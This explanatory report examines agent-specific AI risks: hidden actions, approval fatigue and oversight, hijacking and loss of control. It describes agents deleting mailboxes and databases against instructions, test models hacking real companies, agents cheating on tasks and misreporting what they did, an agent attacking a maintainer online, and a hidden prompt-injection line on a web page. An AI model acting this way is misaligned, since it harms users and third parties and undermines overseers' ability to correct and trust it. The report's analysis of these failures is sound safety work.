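# Risks specific to AI agents: what users do not see, action outside control, hijacking, and interaction among agents

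## What is an AI agent, and which risks are specific to it?

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by choosing and taking actions through other software, with little human direction between steps. It may browse the web, write and run code, send messages or spend money. The Australian AI Safety Institute's definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) also includes the use of a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. Australian organisations already use agents for jobs such as booking appointments, checking stock and drafting emails, according to Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026).

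Agents inherit the faults of the models inside them, and the way agents work creates further risks. In January 2025, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts, listed four of these: users may not know what their agents are doing, agents may operate outside anyone's control, attackers may hijack them, and interactions among agents may create complex new risks.

### The loop

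A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Engineers make it into an agent by adding ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, and connecting it to tools. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a browser, a mailbox, a code runner or a payment service.

The system then runs in a loop. The model receives the goal and a description of the tools as text. It writes one action, such as a search of the user's calendar for free days in May. The scaffolding recognises that text as a command and passes it to the calendar program, which carries it out. The result comes back to the model as text added to what came before, and the model writes its next action. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is complete, or when it reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

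An AI agent's next action depends on the results of its earlier ones, so nobody writes the sequence in advance. A standing order at a bank also moves money without supervision, but it moves the same sum to the same account every month. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* also uses this ability to respond to the outcomes of its own actions to distinguish an agent from a chatbot, which answers and then waits.

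A chatbot's errors therefore affect the world only through a person who reads them. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Such an error costs a passenger money only if they believe it and buy the ticket. An agent that made the same error halfway through its loop could go on to buy the ticket itself.

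Responsibility for an agent is usually split among the user, the deployer and the developer. The user is the person the agent works for. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, perhaps the user's employer or a travel company, and the developer is the company that built the model. They may not know one another, which matters when someone has to work out who could have prevented a failure.

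### One trip, four risks

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under £900, and connects it to her mail, her calendar and a payment card. The agent finds the invitation in her mail and takes the dates from it. It checks her calendar, looks up flights, opens the pages of several hotels, pays for a flight and a room, and emails the organisers her arrival time. That might take forty turns of the loop. Unless she looks for the steps in between, she sees little more than her own request and a closing message that the trip is booked.

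The calendar shows a client meeting on the morning of departure, so the agent moves the meeting and writes to the client to apologise. The user's request did not rule this out. The agent does not mention the change in its closing message, and she hears about it from the client. The agent completed the task and nobody attacked it, but the user did not know what it had done.

One of the hotel pages contains a line of text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI agent reading the page to forward the newest messages in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives this line as text, just as it received her request. If the model follows the instruction, an attacker has hijacked the agent and can steal messages using the mailbox access she granted so that the agent could find an invitation. Security researchers call this method indirect prompt injection.

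Other people going to the same conference have agents too. Several hundred of these agents each hold a provisional seat while they compare prices. Fares jump as the available seats disappear, and the agents release their seats and search again. All the users pay more, even though each agent does what its user asked.

Operation outside anyone's control is harder to illustrate with a trip to Lisbon. In a mild version, the agent might set up a scheduled job that watches for cheaper flights, stores its own copy of the card details, and keeps rebooking long after the user has closed the app and forgotten about it. Her bank can still block the card, however. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for much more serious cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

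Developers and deployers commonly limit an agent's actions in two ways. A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. When an agent books a trip, the obvious place for a prompt is just before the payment. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Both make the agent less useful. An agent in a sandbox with no connection to the airline cannot book a seat, and a user who has to approve all forty steps saves little or no effort by using the agent.

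The main purpose of agents, according to Bengio's 2025 edition, is to reduce the need for human involvement, which makes work faster and cheaper. Reducing human involvement also removes the person who would have caught a mistake. Gradient Institute describes the user's role as shifting from operator to manager, someone who specifies the task and reviews the outcome. Some agents are built into an organisation's systems and run continuously, even when no staff are at work.

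### From the 2025 list to the 2026 edition

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. The executive summary of the 2025 edition covers agents briefly, in a discussion of why risks from general-purpose AI are hard to manage, and gives these four risks as examples of potential challenges. According to the summary, methods for managing the risks of agents were only beginning to appear.

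The experts judged most agents "not yet reliable enough for widespread use", based on evidence up to 5 December 2024. They also recorded rapid progress on SWE-bench, a test in which agents find and fix faults in software. The best score was 2% in October 2023, and it rose from 26% to 42% between May 2024 and the end of the writing period. The body of the 2025 edition also argues that if an advanced agent can make long-term plans and can tell a test from real use, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

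By the second edition, in February 2026, companies had put many more agents into commercial use, and Bengio and colleagues could give a fuller account of how agents fail. Their main point is that an agent's failure can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in before it takes effect. They distinguish general AI failures, such as invented facts and faulty reasoning, from failures in using tools and failures among several agents. In their example of a tool failure, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside service. They treat hijacking separately because an attacker causes it on purpose. They also found early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, though not at a level that would make it possible.

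They also wrote that agents could not yet plan and book travel, because failure rates rise with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, a 70-step task succeeds only about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it explains why small gains in reliability per step can produce large gains in the length of task an agent completes.

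### How far agents have spread, and what they can do

Use is the harder of the two to measure. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the 2026 edition, but that number includes everyone who asks a chatbot a question. For agents, Bengio and colleagues draw on a December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, most of them for software engineering or for operating a computer. The survey didn't count the people using these agents, and it is now two years old.

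Ability is better documented, chiefly by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. Human experts first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need is used to measure each task's difficulty. For each model, the testers then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to that human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself runs.

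In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by the start of 2026, and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. The 2026 edition gave the doubling time as about seven months, but Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with more than twice its estimated horizon. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and had become harder to measure.

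The direction of these figures is much more certain than their exact values. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the test contained few very long tasks, and the testers had often estimated how long those would take a human instead of measuring it.

A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models intensively on such problems. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from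 its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at a success rate of 80%, benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's.

Agents can now attempt a day or more of skilled work without help, which was out of reach when the four-part list appeared, so people have reason to leave them alone for longer. But a 50% time horizon is the task length at which agents fail half the time, so anyone who hands over tasks that long has to be able to tell which results failed.

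### Which risks belong to agents

False statements and bias are faults of language models in general. A chatbot can invent a hotel or rank one group of job applicants below another. An agent can make the same errors, but it may also act on them, paying for the hotel or rejecting the applicants before anyone has read its output.

AI agents take actions, which creates a difficulty that chatbots do not have. An agent works in many steps, each step changes the conditions for the next, and some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A user who sees only the end result may not be able to reconstruct what the agent did.

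Other risks come from what an agent can access. An attacker can plant instructions in a page that a chatbot summarises, but if the chatbot has no tools, the worst outcome is a misleading summary. If the same model has access to a mailbox and a payment card, the attacker can use both. An otherwise harmless error can also do more damage when the agent has more permissions. Loss of control depends on an agent having both access and the ability to act, as well as abilities well beyond those needed to book a flight.

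The remaining risks come from using several agents together. Gradient Institute stresses that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable, because the agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Testing them one at a time will not reveal these problems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), also says that placing several agents in one environment fundamentally changes the risks. Agents that share a base model may also all fail in the same way at once.

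One can object that little of this is new, since engineers have long worked with programs that act, hold passwords and interact. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the earlier research on conventional software and older forms of AI, but say it is unclear how much of it applies to agents built on language models. They also concede that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems is limited.

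Published lists of AI risks have been slow to include this last group. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted them into 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "Multi-agent risks", covers conflict and collusion that arise from incentives, as well as cascading failures and new security weaknesses that arise from the structure of the system. Only about five of the 74 frameworks (7%) mention such risks. The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, so this low figure does not show that the danger is small. The other three risks on the 2025 list have no subdomain reserved for agents. Hijacking, for instance, would fall under security vulnerabilities and attacks, which applies equally to chatbots without tools.

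## Do users know what their agents are doing?

The user who asked an agent to book her trip to Lisbon learned from a client that the agent had moved a meeting. She did not know what the agent could do with her accounts, what it was doing while it worked, what it had done by the time it finished, or why. These gaps have different causes, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### How the four gaps arise

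Uncertainty about what an agent may do starts with its permissions. The user connected her calendar so the agent could look for free days, but the same permission let it move appointments. People usually grant such access once, in broad terms, before they know how the agent will use it.

The wording of a permission can also hide how broad it is. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users write standing rules about which commands it may run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule by June 2026. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python. A rule for Python sounds narrower than one for any command, but a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere.

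Users can often see on the screen what an agent is currently doing. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. An agent may also hand parts of its task to other agents (sub-agents), which work at the same time and return only a short result. A user who follows the main agent's conversation then misses most of the steps.

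When an agent finishes, the easiest record to read is the closing message, which the agent writes itself. The model generates this summary the same way it generates all its other text, and nothing in the loop ensures that it matches the actions the scaffolding carried out. A summary can also be true but incomplete, as the one in Lisbon was.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action. A user can read this text to learn why an agent acted, but it may leave out the consideration that mattered, and some actions have no such text.

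### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any individual action in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers.

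Anthropic interprets the two trends as people moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Counting interruptions also misses any problems that users didn't notice.

The study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved where the work was hardest to check. Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result by running it. Supervision may be quite different in law or medicine.

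### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. Most requests are harmless, so approving without reading is rarely a mistake. Reading carefully takes time on every request and helps only with the rare bad one.

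Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. A plan arrives once and describes something the user cares about, whereas a permission prompt may be a line of code and the fiftieth prompt of the day.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on "YOLO mode", which removes the prompts. Some users accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

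In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped much. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code inside the script.

### Does a person in the loop solve the problem?

Companies often respond to worries about agents by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews or approves the agent's work. There are good reasons to do this. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. An automated check could not have caught these errors, because the participants hadn't yet said what they wanted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*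 (2026) also cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents performed better when they worked together. Catching an agent's mistakes is harder, and three experiments in 2026 tested how well people do it.

In the largest study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

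Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and people protecting a real project would probably be more careful. But the stakes were equally low at the start of a session, so low stakes do not explain why refusals became rarer later.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied finished work instead of single commands. They asked 36 people to each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement, such as handling an unusual case. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

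Participants readily spotted the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%), which the checks did not expose. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Participants with more Python skill did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

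People who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing, which fits with stopping to read. Dissanayake and colleagues could therefore distinguish careful from superficial review better by the time people took than by how sure they felt. Careful review took nearly twice as long, which is a drawback for deployers who use agents to save time.

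Most people who will use agents for travel or email are not programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. They included reading bank transactions, buying a lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

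One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 60% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 54% of the seven. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. It blocked only 40%, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

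Approving an extra action is not always a mistake. Of the 34 people who reviewed every step, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have been glad of the help. But 12 of the 34 also let it read private messages. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages. Yan also recruited some members of the rule-setting group separately, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomized.

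The experiments do not show that human oversight solves the problem. People catch errors when something outside the agent makes them obvious, and they do better with expertise and time. Someone who approves a stream of plausible requests catches few of the bad ones. They may also be unable to intervene effectively. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to.

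### Can users believe what agents report?

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He would have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent, but he tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for this behaviour more systematically. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limited which systems they could attack and how. A second model then checked the full record of each attempt for cheating, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its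 rules.

All five models cheated in some attempts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, based on 475 attempts by each model. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert.

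When the testers asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not assume that they meant to deceive, and some may have misunderstood the rules. A sincere false report is just as misleading to a user who needs to know what happened. Reading the chain of thought did not reliably reveal the cheating either, because the models often did not mention it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

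These were hacking tests with strict rules and a hard goal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score or appears to reach its goal without properly doing the job. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker has results for 20 models.

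In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
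| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The storage problem was gone, so the person who set the task would have had no reason to look further.

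Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by chance. Cheating also varies between models from the same company, as Google's results show, so buyers cannot judge a model by its developer. The scores don't directly measure false reports, since an agent can cheat and then admit it.

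Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions. It rates 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well. The collection shows what kinds of trouble users run into, but not how often, and it can't include damage that users never discovered.

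### What developers disclose

Users who cannot check an agent's work may still want to know how its developer tested it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Gray Swan, an outside company, provides some of the missing information through its tracker. The company says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

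Developers cannot see everything that agents do either. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product. When another organisation builds an agent on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees separate requests and cannot reliably join them into one session. It could not tell, for instance, whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated. A developer can also lose track of agents it runs itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and some agents have no known operator.

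### Which remedies work?

An action log is the most direct remedy for a false or incomplete summary. The scaffolding can record each command as it runs, so the log does not depend on the model's later account of what it did. AISI caught the cheating in its tests by reading such records, but it needed a second model and manual review by staff to get through them, and it warns that its count is a minimum. The Lisbon user might manage to read forty entries, but an hour of programming can produce far more. None of the three experiments on supervision gave people a log and measured whether it helped.

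Previews show the user an action's consequences before it happens. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with a preview of a whole task, although they may reject plans more out of taste than because they have spotted a danger. Even though Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, people who saw every prompt still approved 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for.

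Approving the wrong action does less harm if the user can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes, but does not test, permission prompts that show whether an action is recoverable. Anthropic's study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, so undo could in principle cover nearly everything an agent does. The exceptions include some of the most harmful actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Undo also works only if the user notices the problem in time.

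Asking users only about high-stakes actions should reduce fatigue, and users have tried two versions of this approach. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every excessive action to the participants, yet they blocked no more of these actions than people who were asked about every action. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to build up, so asking less often could still help over weeks of use. But the experiment does show that asking at the right moments does not guarantee good decisions.

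Claude Code's automated check blocks risky actions itself and usually leaves the agent to find a safer alternative. In one case inside Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. However, users choose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may differ in other ways.

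The check also let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, helped to strengthen it, it still missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if they have the time and knowledge to do it properly, but the testers who clicked through prompts did not show that they did.

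The results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to have something other than the agent test the work and make failures visible. Seeing a failure may also make users more alert for a while. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Those numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds, one visible failure will not keep a user alert for long, so the tests have to run every time.

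## How can an agent come to act outside anyone's control?

People call an AI agent "out of control" in three different situations. The mildest is overreach, in which an agent does something its user did not want but someone can still stop it. An unattended agent has nobody watching it, or nobody whom the people it harms can hold accountable. An unstoppable agent keeps running after people have found it and tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for unstoppable agents.

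Overreach is common, and agents have run unattended for days at a time, but nobody has documented an agent that could not be stopped. These three problems also need different remedies. For example, a better permission prompt doesn't help when an owner has forgotten that an agent is running, and an off switch can't restore a file the agent has already deleted.

### Overreach in everyday use

In August 2026 an Australian man, whom reporters call Andrew, asked his agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, popular software that connects a language model to a person's accounts. According to the magazine Information Age, the agent bypassed the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. It removed the customer in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew asked it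 to put the customer back, but it could not.

The booking software did not check whether a customer was allowed to cancel someone else's place. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent meets its literal objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. Andrew's second request made such a conflict likely, because nobody moves up a waiting list unless someone ahead drops out.

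The story rests largely on Andrew's own account. He works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted him. ASD's note relies on the original report by ABC News. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the newest models from leading companies usually refuse such actions. Andrew's agent reportedly used one of Anthropic's models, but it is not clear which.

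In a better-documented case from February 2026, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, before she could stop it. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox. Her real mailbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the text of the session outgrew what the model could process at once, so the software compressed the earlier part and lost her instruction. She could not stop the agent from her phone. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her description of running to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She ended the agent's processes there.

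Yue's instruction was only text in the agent's working record, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A mailbox permission that allowed reading but not deleting would have blocked deletion no matter how much text the software compressed. The agent later apologised and saved a rule to ask for approval in future, but nothing outside the model enforces that rule either.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that a programming agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent had access to the company's live systems and deleted the data with a single command to the cloud provider. Human supervisors cannot reliably react that quickly, so protection has to be in place beforehand.

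### Test models that reached real systems

AI companies have documented overreach most fully in their own safety tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic, disclosed three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew about the error. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. To measure the models' full abilities, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards against hacking that its public products have.

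| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and copied user data | Identified the company as real and carried on |
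| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems when it could not reach its target | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. The models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, and the company largely took this at face value. Anthropic revised that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence about whether the system was real. Clearer signs that it was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but made little difference to its actions,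 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now blames two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means they interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, which means they are willing to pursue the task even when that could cause harm.

In the same experiments, the internal research model continued the attack in most runs when researchers restarted it, so its original stop may have been luck. This weakens the evidence for Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better, which relied on the newest of the three models having stopped by itself. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a line in the prompt about permitted targets might have prevented some of the harm.

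Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious. But the search reveals little about how a model behaves when it has such an opportunity. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could differ.

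Anthropic assessed its own models and found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to staff and records.

On 5 August Meta said that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes this incident to a configuration error. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Irregular had again left the connection open. Because the Meta and Anthropic cases share a supplier, they are not fully independent evidence. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the disclosure raised fundamental questions about containment and real-time detection. Google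 confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

An agent can also act outside anyone's control without a configuration error. The UK's AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August in which its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

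Training probably contributes. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Vincent Conitzer says that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks. His colleague Maarten Sap says that models learn to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems. Both conditions were present in Anthropic's tests, where the prompt called for an attack and, in at least two of the incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target.

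Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the disclosures also worked as "highly effective hype marketing". Companies benefit when the public thinks their models are powerful, but that motive does not easily explain why Anthropic replaced its first account with a more damaging one.

### Agents that nobody is watching

Anthropic could have stopped any of these runs, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but the agents were unattended and the company did not know that they needed stopping. It found the first three incidents in July, when it checked its records after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either.

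Sometimes outsiders cannot tell who operates an agent. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the contribution. Willison (2026) records that the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for supposed prejudice.

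In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructs the agent's activity from public data. It worked day and night for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. It later posted an apology and kept offering code to other projects. Shambaugh did not know who ran it, so he publicly asked anyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said their guidance consisted of replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, yet they left the agent running for six days afterwards. The file that defined the agent's character, which the agent could edit, included the line "Don't stand down". Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, estimates a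 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without anyone's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. Nobody can verify the operator's story.

The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which kept it away from the operator's personal data but still let it publish posts about other people. It also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked, asked the operator to shut it down, and the account became inactive. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but Shambaugh had no way of knowing who the operator was.

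Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, foresaw much of this in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a July 2024 essay in The Atlantic. He worried about neglect as well as malice. People can start an agent and forget about it, and it keeps following its instructions after circumstances have changed. Others may not know what it is, who started it, or who has the authority to turn it off. Zittrain compared such agents to space junk, abandoned satellites that can still collide with working ones.

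His remedy borrowed from the internet, where each packet of data carries a limit on how many times machines can pass it on, so a lost packet does not circulate forever. An agent could likewise have a limit on its running time, number of actions or impact. Agents meant to run indefinitely or have large effects could face more scrutiny and might need something like a licence plate, which the law requires for cars but not for bicycles.

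### Identifiers, registration, expiry dates and liability

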